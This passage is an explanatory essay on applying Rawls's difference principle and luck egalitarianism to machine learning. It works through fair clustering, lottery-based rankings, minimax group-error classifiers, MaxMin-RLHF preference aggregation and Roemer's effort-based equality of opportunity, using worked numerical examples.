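Later work used records of people, but it changed who counts as least advantaged. *Exploring Rawlsian Fairness for K-Means Clustering* took 1,000 records, 267 of women and 733 of men, from Adult, a dataset of US census records. It defined a person's benefit as 8, the largest possible distance, minus their distance from their cluster's representative. It treated whichever sex had the lower average benefit as the less advantaged group.

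To find out how much better the worse-off group could do, the researchers ran k-means 5,000 times with five clusters and different starting points. Among the groupings in which women did worse than men, the one with the highest overall average was not the best for women.

They then tried to improve on the grouping with the highest overall average by moving people between clusters. At each step, the program first searched for a move that would help both sexes. If there was none, it searched for one that would help women while lowering the overall average least. Moving one person at a time took 261 steps. Moving two at a time took 152 and followed almost the same path. Each step had nearly 8 million possible pairs of moves, so the program tested only combinations of the most promising single moves.

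Both searches stopped when women and men had the same average benefit. A much cruder method, running k-means 5,000 times and keeping the result that was best for women, gave women a higher average than either search did. Men did at least as well as women in that result, so both sexes were better off than at the end of the searches. Under the difference principle, the k-means result is therefore preferable to the equality that the searches reached.

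In a follow-up, *Towards Fairer Centroids in k-means Clustering*, Simoes, Deepak P and MacCarthaigh (2024) ask whether methods should improve a group's average over the whole dataset. An earlier method, fair k-means, minimises the average squared distance of whichever group does worst overall. It can make up for a group's poor representation in one place by improving it in another. Suppose an ethnic minority lives far from the polling station in one town. Fair k-means may move another town's polling station closer to the minority voters there and further from their neighbours. The overall averages become more equal, but the minority voters in the first town still have just as far to travel.

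Simoes and colleagues instead identify the worst-off group within each cluster and try to reduce its average distance from the cluster's representative. They give this aim the same weight as the ordinary k-means objective. In tests on 46,033 records from the Adult dataset and 30,000 records of credit card clients, the method considerably narrowed the gaps between groups within clusters. However, the group that was worst off overall ended up farther from its representatives than under plain k-means. The researchers defend this result by arguing that helping the overall worst-off group could hurt another group that is worst off in a particular cluster.

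That defence is plausible for polling stations, where a voter gains nothing if people in another town have a short walk. It is harder to accept if one group is disadvantaged in most clusters and the clusters all lead to the same kind of decision, such as whether to grant a loan. In either version, a person with a very large burden gets no special protection if the rest of their group is doing well.

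Other researchers have tried different objectives. Vakilian's survey of the algorithms, *Fair Clustering*, describes a family of objectives with an adjustable setting that moves gradually from the total cost to the cost of the worst-off group. It also describes methods that cap the total cost and then minimise unfairness within that limit, including a leximin version. *UniFair* (2026) focuses on how clearly the clusters separate people, which it calculates from each record's two nearest representatives. In each round it finds the group that is worst off by that measure and moves the representatives in that group's favour, while the usual k-means term keeps the clusters compact.

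### What each cluster receives

All these methods treat a shorter distance as a benefit. Dickerson and colleagues object that people also care about what happens to their cluster. A recruitment company might advertise well-paid jobs to one cluster and badly paid jobs to another. Someone at the exact centre of the second cluster would have a distance of zero but see worse-paid jobs than someone at the edge of the first, whose distance is large.

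One proposal is that a person's benefit should depend on both their distance to their representative and the outcome their cluster receives, and that people may weigh these differently. In the example given, two regions each contain equal numbers of people from two groups. People want to be close to their representative but also value being in a mixed cluster, as parents might when choosing a school. Mixing requires little extra travel in one region and a great deal in the other.

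If every cluster must be mixed, each group gets an average benefit of at most 2r, where r is a unit of distance, because people in the second region travel so far. Minimising the worse-off group's distance, without regard to mixing, also gives at most 2r. If the planner instead maximises the worse-off group's benefit, counting both travel and mixing, the clusters are mixed only where this adds little travel, and each group gets at least 3r. Dickerson and colleagues therefore still use a version of maximin, applied to groups and to this fuller measure of benefit.

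Rules that require equal distances can do worse still. In another of their examples, there are two pairs of almost identical people, the pairs are very different from each other, and a fifth person is halfway between them. Ordinary clustering keeps each pair together, and everyone is close to a representative. But suppose the representatives must be real people, and similar people's distances from their representatives may differ by at most a fixed multiple. If one member of a pair is the representative, that person's distance is zero, so the other member's distance, however tiny, breaks the rule. The person in the middle must therefore represent all five. Both pairs are then far from their representative and nobody is closer to one than before, which is levelling down.

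The same objection about outcomes affects how much fairness a clustering needs. Deepak P (2020), in *Whither Fair Clustering?*, notes that an employer who sorts applications into hundreds of clusters will eventually only shortlist or reject them. A balanced shortlist therefore doesn't require every cluster to be balanced. The program could wait until the employer has shortlisted one cluster, then take that choice into account when regrouping the remaining applications. Vakilian's survey describes a formal version in which the groups have to be in proportion only among the people who receive each outcome. A fast exact algorithm exists for this version if each cluster's outcome is known in advance and the number of possible outcomes is fixed, whereas balancing every cluster is computationally hard.

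Dickerson and colleagues also criticise how researchers test their methods. Most papers use old public datasets without explaining why anyone would need to cluster those records, and many try several numbers of clusters instead of looking for the one that suits the data. Different clustering methods can group the same records very differently, and there is usually no correct answer to check the results against. The burden on a particular person may therefore depend on technical choices that the papers do not justify.

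### People at the edges of clusters

Fair clustering methods rarely remove all unfairness, and researchers usually report how much remains. Deepak P asks who bears the remaining unfairness, and in particular whether its distribution satisfies the difference principle. He found in 2020 that nobody had studied this.

Poor representation probably falls on people at the edges of clusters. Many fair methods start from k-means and then move some people to other clusters to meet a fairness target, such as a similar share of women in each. The easiest people to move are those who are almost as close to another cluster's representative as to their own. Suppose that most job applicants have either no career break or a long one, for example after having a child. Someone with a medium break is between the two clusters and may be put in either for reasons unrelated to their suitability. This could help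 or hurt them, depending on what the employer decides about that cluster.

Another method balances clusters by pairing each woman with a man who has a similar record and putting both in the same cluster. If no man has a record similar to a woman's, she is paired with a less similar man and may land in a cluster that suits her badly. Balancing the clusters this way burdens people with unusual records more than others.

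People who are poorly represented may face extra scrutiny as well as decisions that fit them badly. Analysts often flag records far from their representative as anomalies. Dickerson and colleagues point out that a fair method could therefore lead analysts to flag one group more often if it assigns that group's members to more distant representatives. In surveillance, Deepak P and Abraham worry that people at the edge of a cluster may face extra checks because an analyst considers its representative suspicious, even though they have little in common with that representative.

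Deepak P and Abraham suspect that people with few close neighbours in the data also tend to belong to minorities, but they left this for future work. If they are right, helping these people would often help disadvantaged groups too. Four years later, Dickerson and colleagues reported that papers on fair clustering hardly ever measured how the extra burden was divided between groups. The way the algorithms work gives good reason to think that the leftover burdens fall on people at the edges of the data, but the evidence is still mainly constructed examples.

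### A distance limit for each person

An alternative to minimising the largest distance is to limit how far each person can be from their representative. Under the usual individually fair rule, from 2020, a person's limit is the radius of the circle around them that contains their n/k nearest neighbours, where n is the number of people and k is the number of clusters. If the clusters were equal in size, each would have n/k members, so a person can reasonably expect a representative within that distance. The limit is smaller for people in crowded parts of the data than for those with few similar people around them.

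This rule protects isolated people less than maximin does. When the four people in the earlier example form one cluster, each person's limit is their distance from the farthest other person. The limit is 4 for (1,2) and (5,2), and 3.16 for the other two. All three representatives in the table meet these limits, including the k-median one, which is 3.00 from (5,2), so the rule does not determine which of the three is fairest.

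Keeping everyone within their limit at a reasonable cost can also be very hard. Dabas, Khuller and Maiti (2026), in *Individually Fair Facility Location*, study a planner who chooses which sites to open, such as clinics, when each site has an opening cost and each client has their own distance limit. They construct cases in which every client has a limit of 1 and is at distance 1 from some sites and distance 3 from all the others. Any plan that keeps everyone below three times their limit must then open a site at distance 1 from each client. Finding the smallest such set of sites is the set cover problem, which no fast algorithm can solve even roughly in all cases unless P = NP, and most computer scientists consider that very unlikely.

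Therefore, no fast deterministic algorithm can keep everyone's distance below three times their limit and also guarantee a total cost within a fixed multiple of the minimum. This contradicts a guarantee that other researchers published earlier in 2026. Dabas and colleagues propose an algorithm that serves every client within exactly three times their limit, at no more than 1.725 times the lowest cost of a plan that respects the original limits.

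Real data proved much easier than these worst cases. In tests with 1,000 clients drawn from either Adult or a set of bank marketing records, the algorithm served at least 99.8 percent of clients within their limits, and nobody was farther away than 1.5 times their limit. A simpler greedy method kept everyone within their limit, at an average cost about 1.5 percent above the lowest possible. A third method, whose guarantee holds only when all clients have the same limit, placed one client at 216 times their limit. Stricter limits also raised the estimated minimum cost. With moderate opening costs, it was 47 to 79 percent higher when each client had to get the nearest possible site than when the limits were four times as large.

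Maity, Das and Dasgupta (2025), in *Local Search-based Individually Fair Clustering with Outliers*, handle isolated people differently, by leaving them out. Their example is a bank that groups customers to offer each group a suitable loan. A few customers with odd spending habits, or with errors in their records, can distort the offers for everyone else. The algorithm first sets aside the people with the largest limits, who are in the sparsest parts of the data, and later others who are far from every representative. It then tries to keep each remaining person's distance from a representative within a small multiple of that person's limit.

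In tests on Adult and a bank dataset, each with about 40,000 records, the method discarded between 463 and 905 records, depending on the number of clusters. It discarded 14,000 of the about 240,000 records in a third dataset. For the people who remained in the first two datasets, the largest distance was between 1.05 and 2.20 times the person's limit, and it generally fell as the number of clusters grew.

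Discarding a record makes sense if it contains an error, but a correct record can look just as unusual. The applicant with ten years of experience, in a group where everyone else had two to four, is the sort of person the algorithm would discard. If the employer then read that application separately, the grouping would not burden the applicant. But the method does not require this, and Maity and colleagues leave out the people it discards when they report how far the worst-off person is from a representative.

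## Classifiers and rankings designed for the worst off

In clustering, each person's burden is a distance, which varies in size, but a classifier is either right or wrong about each person, so the burden is all or nothing. Maximin over individuals therefore ranks all imperfect classifiers equally, and leximin ranks them only by their number of errors.

Designers can make maximin usable again by changing what the burden list contains. They can list each person's risk of a burden, which a lottery can spread more evenly than a fixed decision can. Or they can list each group's error rate, which could be 5 percent or 30 percent.

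### Rankings drawn by lottery

Suppose two equally good candidates want one job. If the employer simply picks one, the other gets a benefit of 0. If the employer tosses a coin, each has an expected benefit of 0.5, so the minimum expected benefit rises from 0 to 0.5. One candidate still ends up with nothing, so the lottery only helps if a fair chance is worth something to the person who loses.

*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) uses lotteries to share out the burden of a group fairness rule. In its example, an employer ranks four men and four women by score, and the men come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th. The rule requires that, at every cutoff from third place down, each sex hold at least half of the places up to that point, rounded down. The best places the men can then take are 1st, 2nd, 5th and 7th, so they lose at least three places between them. In any single ranking, at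 least one man loses two or more places, because one of them must be placed 7th or lower and all four were originally 5th or higher.

A lottery over four rankings, each of which obeys the rule, spreads the loss evenly.

| Ranking | Probability | Man 1st by score | Man 2nd by score | Man 4th by score | Man 5th by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single ranking | none | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Lottery, ranking 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
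| Lottery, ranking 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Lottery, ranking 3 | 1/16 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Lottery, ranking 4 | 3/16 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Average place in the lottery | | 1.75 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 5.75 |

Each man loses 0.75 of a place on average, which is three places divided equally among four people. (The published list puts the last man 8th in the second ranking, but he must be 7th for the reported loss of 0.75 to be correct.) García-Soriano and Bonchi prove that a higher-scoring person never has worse expected prospects than a lower-scoring person of the same group. A single draw can still reverse the order, as in the fourth ranking, where the man with the lowest score of the four comes first overall.

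Their algorithm applies leximin to expected values. It finds the lottery with the highest minimum, fixes the values of the people who cannot rise above that minimum, and then maximises the minimum among everyone else, repeating this until it has fixed everyone's value. There are too many possible rankings to list, so the program builds the lottery from a small number of them. It gives more weight to people who are doing badly and looks for the best ranking under those weights. This search is simple when the rule only sets upper limits on each group, because the program can fill the places from the top, each time taking the person with the most weight whom the limits allow.

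One test used the 1,000 highest-scoring men and the 1,000 highest-scoring women on the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Only four women were in the top 100. When the rule required about 30 percent women at every point in the ranking, the best single ranking moved one person down 358 places. Under the lottery, nobody's expected loss was more than 186 places, and a standard measure of ranking quality fell by less than 1 percent. Among 1,000 applicants to US law schools, where men's and women's scores were much closer, the lottery reduced the worst loss from 10 places to about 5.5.

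These expected losses are most meaningful when the same search is repeated many times, as when recruiters look for staff on LinkedIn. Each search can draw a new ranking, so people's average places approach their expected ones. A university admits students once a year, so the procedure is fair to an unlucky applicant, but later draws don't offset the bad luck. García-Soriano and Bonchi suggest publishing the whole lottery in advance and making the draw in public.

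### Weighted lotteries for scarce places

If a candidate's benefit is simply the chance of getting the place, maximin gives both candidates the same chance even when one is much better qualified. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend lotteries without requiring equal chances. They use the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason of fairness why somebody is owed a good. People with stronger claims should have a better chance, but those with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and would survive the transplant with probabilities of 51 and 49 percent. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance because of a difference of two percentage points. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives them 51 and 49 percent chances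 of getting the kidney.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can be seriously unfair when one claim is much stronger than another. If the probabilities were 99 and 1 percent, the kidney would occasionally go to the patient who would almost certainly die anyway. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose partial lotteries. With 100 places, for example, the 50 strongest candidates might get places outright while the next 100 enter a lottery for the other 50.

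Their other argument is that predictions are often too uncertain to justify a strict cut-off. They used 2003 data on 78,294 Swiss jobseekers who had received no help from employment programmes, 44 percent of whom were still out of work a year later. If an agency had offered help to the quarter with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, only about 63 percent of those selected would have been out of work for a year. Since the model was wrong about more than a third of them, small differences in score near the cut-off carried little information. Allocating half of the places by a partial lottery lowered that share by just 0.8 percentage points.

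Another version by Jain and colleagues reduced accuracy even less. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places outright to people whom all 11 selected, and entered the others in a lottery weighted by how many models had selected them. With one common type of model, this allocated 32 percent of the places by chance and lowered the share of correct selections from 64.3 to 64.1 percent.

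Lotteries can also prevent the same people from being rejected everywhere. If four employers use the same model and each interviews the top quarter of the same applicants, 75 percent of the applicants get no interview. If each employer instead picked its quarter by a separate lottery with equal odds, about 32 percent would get none (0.75⁴). Realistic lotteries would give better candidates better odds. In simulations with at least three employers, a partial lottery that lowered expected quality by 2 percent produced a drop of more than 20 percent in the share of people whom every employer rejected.

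Jain and colleagues do not want courts to decide cases by lottery. Defendants do not compete for a limited number of correct verdicts, so each is entitled to a separate judgment on the evidence. The same seems true of medical diagnosis. A lottery works well when there are too few places for everyone, but many classifiers make other kinds of decisions.

### Minimising the largest group error

Averaging over groups works whether or not places are scarce. Suppose a system judges 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and its designers can choose between two models.

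| | Errors in A | Errors in B | All errors | Largest group error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 | 30% |
| Model 2 | 81 (9%) | 15 (15%) | 96 | 15% |

Ordinary training selects model 1 because it makes fewer errors overall. The alternative, which computer scientists call minimax, is to choose the model whose highest group error rate is lowest. This is maximin applied to burdens. It selects model 2, which makes 15 fewer errors in B but 36 more in A, or 21 more overall. This leaves open whether B's gain justifies A's extra errors, and whether a demographic group is the right unit.

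Minimax avoids the levelling down that equal error rates can require. To equalise the groups at 15 percent, the designers would have to add 54 errors in A without helping anyone in B. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that, in general, no group has a higher error rate under a minimax model than under one that equalises the rates.

They find minimax models by setting up a game between a "learner" and a "regulator", both of them parts of the program. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the population, and every round has two steps:

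1. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error.
2. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's error rate.

In the example, B starts with 10 percent of the weight, so the learner picks model 1. B's higher error rate increases its weight each round, and once B has more than about 21 percent, the learner switches to model 2. The final system chooses at random among the models from all the rounds, so the early choices of model 1 matter less as the rounds accumulate. For two groups, the published guarantee requires about 3,500 rounds to get within one percentage point of the smallest possible maximum.

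That guarantee assumes the learner can always find the best model for the current weights. This is realistic for some methods of predicting numbers, but no efficient method does it for yes/no errors in general, so Diana and colleagues use approximations for those. The size of the smallest group also limits how well the results carry over to new people, since a few dozen records give only a rough estimate of an error rate.

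A second algorithm lets designers accept a somewhat higher maximum error rate to reduce total errors. If they allow an error rate of 20 percent in B, they can use model 1 for a randomly chosen third of decisions and model 2 for the rest. The expected number of errors is then 69 in A and 20 in B, seven fewer in total than with model 2 alone. The algorithm can also cap false positives or false negatives separately. Minimising only the largest false positive rate would be pointless, because a bank could bring it to zero by refusing everyone.

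### The Rawls classifier

In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), Shah, Gupta and colleagues deal with the two kinds of error by dividing each group according to the correct answer. For loans, this gives separate error rates for creditworthy women, women who would default, creditworthy men and men who would default. The "Rawls classifier" minimizes the largest of these rates. Refusing everyone no longer looks fair, since it misjudges every creditworthy applicant.

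The division also reveals errors that a group's average hides. If 90 of 100 applicants in a group would repay, a bank that approves all 100 is 90 percent accurate for the group but wrong about all 10 who would default. Shah and colleagues prove that, under any Rawls classifier that does not give everyone the same answer, at least two subgroups tie for the highest error rate, one made up of people who should get a yes and the other of people who should get a no.

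Computing the ideal Rawls classifier would require knowing the exact distribution of the data, so one proposal is to adjust existing models. Its simplest method keeps a model's scores and moves the cut-off, using only the average and spread of the scores in each subgroup. It finds the group whose good and bad cases are hardest to tell apart and places the cut-off between the average scores of that group's good and bad cases.

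This rule can fail when one group has lower scores overall. Suppose defaulters average 50 and repayers 70 in group A, while in group B they average 30 and 55. The scores in each subgroup follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Repayers and defaulters are harder to tell apart in A, so the rule sets the cut-off at 60, and the bank refuses 69 percent of B's repayers. A cut-off of 52.5 would reduce the largest error rate to 40 percent, shared by B's repayers and A's defaulters. The method needs to compare subgroups across groups as well as within them.

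The methods nevertheless did well in most of the tests. Shah and colleagues compared three versions with the original neural network and with an established way of correcting its decisions. On census data about incomes, all three lowered the largest error rate by 35 to 40 percent. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, two versions lowered it by 40 to 50 percent and the third by about 20 percent. For a model that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia, two versions lowered it by only 10 to 15 percent, and the third did slightly worse than the established correction. The methods don't require retraining the network, which is useful when a company will not release its training data.

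### Groups that nobody has recorded

Minimax training requires data on who belongs to which group, which an operator may not have. A speech recogniser, for example, may work badly for people with a certain accent even though its operator has never recorded anyone's accent. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to protect such people. It cites the difference principle and treats accuracy as a resource to distribute.

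Their objective is to minimise the average loss of the worst-off possible group that makes up at least a certain share of users. In practice, training ignores everyone whose loss is below some threshold and squares the amount by which everyone else's loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.4 counts for 0, a loss of 0.7 for 0.04, and a loss of 0.9 for 0.16.

People whom a system serves badly tend to stop using it, so the next version has less data about them and may serve them even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with two groups that started at the same size. Under ordinary training, accuracy for one group usually collapsed after about 300 rounds, while their method kept it at about 80 percent.

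They also tested an autocomplete program for tweets, trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Paid participants retyped tweets from one of the two sets with the program's help. When the simulation let users leave over time, the new method raised median satisfaction among users of African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly.

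With yes/no errors, however, the original difficulty returns. Suppose the designers of the two models above know only that the worst-off group contains at least 100 of the 1,000 people. The worst possible group of 100 includes all 75 people whom model 1 misjudges, or all 96 whom model 2 misjudges. A method that protects every possible group therefore just counts errors again and selects model 1, which is worse for B. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee can be weak for yes/no losses, and they train their own models on graded losses, such as how little probability a model gave to the right answer. They consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. It can also treat faulty records as a badly served minority.

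### Groups that are harder to predict

A high error rate may mean that a model neglects a group, or that the available data say little about anyone in it. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, try to separate the two. For each group, they compare a model's error with that of a simple baseline, such as guessing the average for everyone, and with the lowest error that any available model could achieve for that group alone. A group's relative improvement is

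(baseline error − actual error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

and they select the model that makes the smallest relative improvement as large as possible.

Comparing models by relative improvement can reverse the choice between models 1 and 2. Suppose the baseline misjudges 10 percent of A and 50 percent of B, and the lowest possible rates are 5 percent for A and 10 percent for B. Model 1 achieves all of the possible improvement for A and half of it for B. Model 2 achieves 20 percent of it for A and 87.5 percent for B. The group that gains the smaller share gets 50 percent under model 1 but only 20 percent under model 2, so relative improvement selects model 1.

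Han and colleagues illustrate the case for their measure with white and non-white workers in North Dakota. In 2018 census survey data, age is about ten times as useful for predicting income among non-white workers as among white workers. One existing method minimises the largest gap between a group's error and its lowest possible error. It achieved 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but its predictions for white workers were worse than guessing the average, with a relative improvement of −74 percent. Han and colleagues' method achieved 57 percent for both groups. It also guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the available models.

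Large differences in predictability seem to be common. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of a US state, a personal characteristic and a way of dividing workers into two groups. The two groups had roughly the same room for improvement in only 27 percent of the combinations, and the difference was more than twofold in 26 percent.

Relative improvement is a sensible way to share a model's benefits, but it departs from the difference principle. In the example above, it leaves B with a 30 percent error rate, although another model would halve that rate. Han and colleagues class the ordinary minimax rule as the "Rawlsian" rule, and they do not claim that their own rule is better in every setting.

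### A hiring test with biased records

Every method that minimises errors depends on records to define what counts as an error. An experiment in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (Naser, 2025) shows how badly such a method can go wrong when the records are biased, although Naser presents the experiment as a success for Rawlsian methods. He generated 1,500 artificial job candidates and gave women, non-binary people and some other groups lower hiring scores to imitate discrimination. A standard model learned that rejecting these candidates was usually "correct". Its accuracy was 83.6 percent for women and only 61.8 percent for men, so men were the worst-off group by accuracy even though the data did not penalise them.

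Naser then tried several Rawlsian changes. One altered how the model learned and raised the lowest group accuracy to 65.4 percent, the best result, but hardly changed who was hired. Another kept the original model and searched for a cut-off that would help the groups with the lowest accuracy while keeping at least 90 percent of the original overall accuracy. It raised the hiring rate of the groups Naser counts as worst off from 22.5 to 33.4 percent, and he recommends it as the most reliable way to apply the difference principle.

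Much of that gain came from hiring more people. The search lowered the cut-off to about 0.30, and the share of all candidates hired rose from 23.2 to 34.0 percent. An employer with a fixed number of jobs could not hire more people. Men's hiring rate rose by 17.3 percentage points, although they were the group the simulated discrimination had spared. The experiment is better evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of disadvantage when the records are unfair.

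### Language models and differing preferences

Researchers have also applied maximin to training language models. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a "reward model" to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, a single reward model mostly reflects the majority. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the unfairness therefore begins with the training objective, before anyone uses the system.

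MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, trains a separate reward model for each group of people, then adjusts the language model to maximise the lowest average reward of any group, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The burden in this case is getting answers that suit other people better.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the maximin method works poorly for small minorities. They repeated an experiment with film reviews in which the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. The minority had to make up about 20 percent of the people before its results came close to the majority's. The problem was the minority's reward model, not the maximin objective. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate, and training then optimizes for a distorted version of what the group wants.

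Their remedy is to learn from everyone's comparisons which traits people care about, and to use each group's own comparisons only to learn how much weight it gives each trait. For instance, a minority that likes concise answers may still agree with the majority about accuracy. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, the model's answers won comparisons up to 20 percent more often with this method than with MaxMin-RLHF.

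Comparisons also show only how much more a group likes one answer than another. They do not fix a zero point for the group's rewards, and more data would not change that. If developers added 5 to all of one group's rewards, the rewards would predict its choices equally well, but a different group might then have the lowest reward, which could change whom the training helps. Developers have to choose a common scale, and maximin gives them no basis for that choice.

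*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and similar methods make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice. People may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, since a group that appears very dissatisfied can pull the training in its direction. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. Its main example is another lottery, random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences.

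## The case that costs should follow choice and not luck

Maximin, leximin and the minimax methods compare people only by the size of their burdens, so they treat someone who gambled away their savings the same as someone who lost them in a flood. Luck egalitarians object to this.

Luck egalitarians start from Rawls's premise that nobody deserves their family or their talents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called these the results of a social and a natural lottery. Luck egalitarians conclude that disadvantages are unjust when people did not choose them, a reason that does not apply to chosen disadvantages.

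Suppose two sisters inherit equally good farms and are equally skilled. One works long days and earns $50,000 a year. The other spends most of her time fishing and earns $10,000. If income is the measure, the difference principle favours taxing the first sister to support the second, up to the point where higher taxes would reduce that support. But the second sister could have earned as much and preferred the free time, so the tax makes the first sister pay for the second's leisure. Dworkin held that people should pay the price of the lives they choose, measured by what others have to give up. The philosopher Richard Arneson treats equality as the default but thinks it fitting to hold people responsible for the foreseeable results of voluntary choices. G. A. Cohen considered the distinction between choice and luck the fundamental one for an egalitarian.

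If a flood had ruined the second sister's farm, luck egalitarians would want her to have the support, and their view would be more demanding than Rawls's. The difference principle accepts any gap that remains when raising taxes further would leave her with less. A luck egalitarian would still call that gap unjust, but might tolerate it because closing it would hurt her.

### The same burden with two causes

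In the earlier cluster of four people, moving the representative helped the person at (5,2) but left the other three farther from it. Suppose the first coordinate is the number of years an applicant has spent outside ordinary employment. The applicant at (5,2) might have spent five years out of work because of a disability, or might have turned down office jobs and spent those years as a travelling puppeteer.

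The record and the distance are the same in both versions, so under maximin the representative moves in both. Luck egalitarians would support the move for the disabled applicant, who did not choose the years away. In the puppeteer's case, they would ask why three other people should accept a worse match to accommodate a career the puppeteer preferred.

Austria's public employment service used an algorithm that systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes (Baumann, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, 2025). Luck egalitarians would object to this even if the scores were accurate, because none of those traits is a choice.

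Deepak P and Abraham measure the largest distance partly because of luck egalitarianism, but that distance depends only on where people and representatives are, so it contains no information about luck. Even their non-standard version of the theory, which favours victims of bad luck, would require identifying those victims.

The verdict on the puppeteer is less certain than the verdict on the disabled applicant, because option luck covers only risks that a person should have anticipated. A puppeteer can expect low pay, but may not expect an employer to judge them years later on somebody else's file. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a person deliberately develops a taste for leisure driving while petrol is cheap, then faces a steep price rise that they did not choose.

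### Measuring effort by rank

Someone must define what counts as choice before an algorithm can apply luck egalitarianism. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) adapts a method from the economist John Roemer that divides the facts about a person into circumstances, for which the person is not accountable, and "effort", which covers everything for which the person is accountable. The paper does not specify which facts belong in each category. Roemer proposed that each society decide this democratically.

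Circumstances also influence effort, which makes effort hard to compare across groups. Suppose three students with free evenings study for 10, 20 and 30 hours a week, and three with evening jobs study for 4, 8 and 12. By hours alone, the hardest-working student with a job makes barely more effort than the least hardworking student without one. Roemer argues that the spread of hours within a group is a feature of the group, for which no individual member is responsible. He therefore measures effort by a person's rank within their group. The students who study for 20 and 8 hours are each in the middle of their group, so they count as making equal effort.

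The requirement is that people at the same rank have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances. If F is the distribution of outcomes, c and c′ are any two circumstances, and π is a rank, then

F(outcome | c, π) = F(outcome | c′, π) for every π.

Heidari and colleagues contrast this with Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, which they formalise by comparing people with the same absolute level of effort.

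The difference shows if a university has $8,400 to divide among the six students as scholarships.

| Student | Hours | $100 per hour | Equal pay at each rank | Flat pay for students with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free evenings, lowest | 10 | $1,000 | $700 | $700 |
| Free evenings, middle | 20 | $2,000 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Free evenings, highest | 30 | $3,000 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Evening job, lowest | 4 | $400 | $700 | $1,400 |
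| Evening job, middle | 8 | $800 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Evening job, highest | 12 | $1,200 | $2,100 | $1,400 |
| Average, free evenings | 20 | $2,000 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Average, evening jobs | 8 | $800 | $1,400 | $1,400 |

Equal pay at each rank satisfies Roemer's condition, but it also gives $700 to someone who studied for 10 hours and $1,400 to someone who studied for 8. Roemer can reply that 10 hours is little for a person with free evenings. This is a good reply if the jobs cause the whole difference between the groups. But if some of the students with jobs would have studied little anyway, the method credits them with effort they did not make.

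The method also depends on which circumstances the designers list. If they leave out illness, a student who has free evenings but is often ill is ranked among healthy students. Adding illness would fix this, but each addition makes the groups smaller, and a rank in a group of one is meaningless.

Heidari and colleagues had to simplify the method to make it practical. Usually no single model is best for every rank, so they average each group's outcomes over its ranks and choose the model that gives the worst-off group the highest average. This is the same as the group's ordinary average, so the ranks no longer affect the choice. They present this as a convenience, since nobody then has to measure effort.

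The last column of the table shows that the simplified measure does not by itself account for effort. Students with jobs get the same amount however much they study, and the student who studied for 4 hours gets twice as much as the one who studied for 10. Both groups still average $1,400, so this scheme scores as well as equal pay at each rank on the simplified measure, which is again maximin applied to groups. Effort affects the result only if designers include it in their definition of a benefit, for instance by defining a benefit as the outcome a person gets minus the outcome their effort warrants.

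The framework is more useful for exposing the assumptions about responsibility in familiar fairness rules. Equalized odds compares people with the same true outcome, such as everyone who repaid a loan. Heidari and colleagues show that this rule matches equality of opportunity if those people are equally accountable for that outcome. A rival rule, predictive value parity, requires predictions to be right equally often in each group. It fits Roemer's approach if the prediction itself measures what people are accountable for. Drink-driving law works roughly like this, because it punishes drivers for the risk they took, although most never crash.

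### Luck that falls unevenly on groups

Even a good procedure treats some equally deserving people differently by chance. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, accept this and distinguish unjust outcomes from unfair procedures. Suppose a court convicts innocent people born on odd dates more often than innocent people born on even dates. Each of those convictions is unjust, but on the paper's view the procedure may still be fair, because people born on odd dates are not a socially salient group, meaning one that matters in many kinds of social interaction. The procedure would be unfair if it convicted 30 percent of innocent Black men and 20 percent of innocent white men, even if something other than race caused the difference.

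Their principle, fair equality of chances, uses three variables. J is whatever justifies unequal outcomes, such as need, effort or responsibility. G is membership of a socially salient group, and U is the benefit a person receives. The principle requires that, for any two groups g and g′ and every value j,

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j).

People with equal claims must have the same expected benefit whichever group they belong to. Loi and colleagues present this as a necessary condition of fairness, so a procedure that meets it can still be unfair for another reason.

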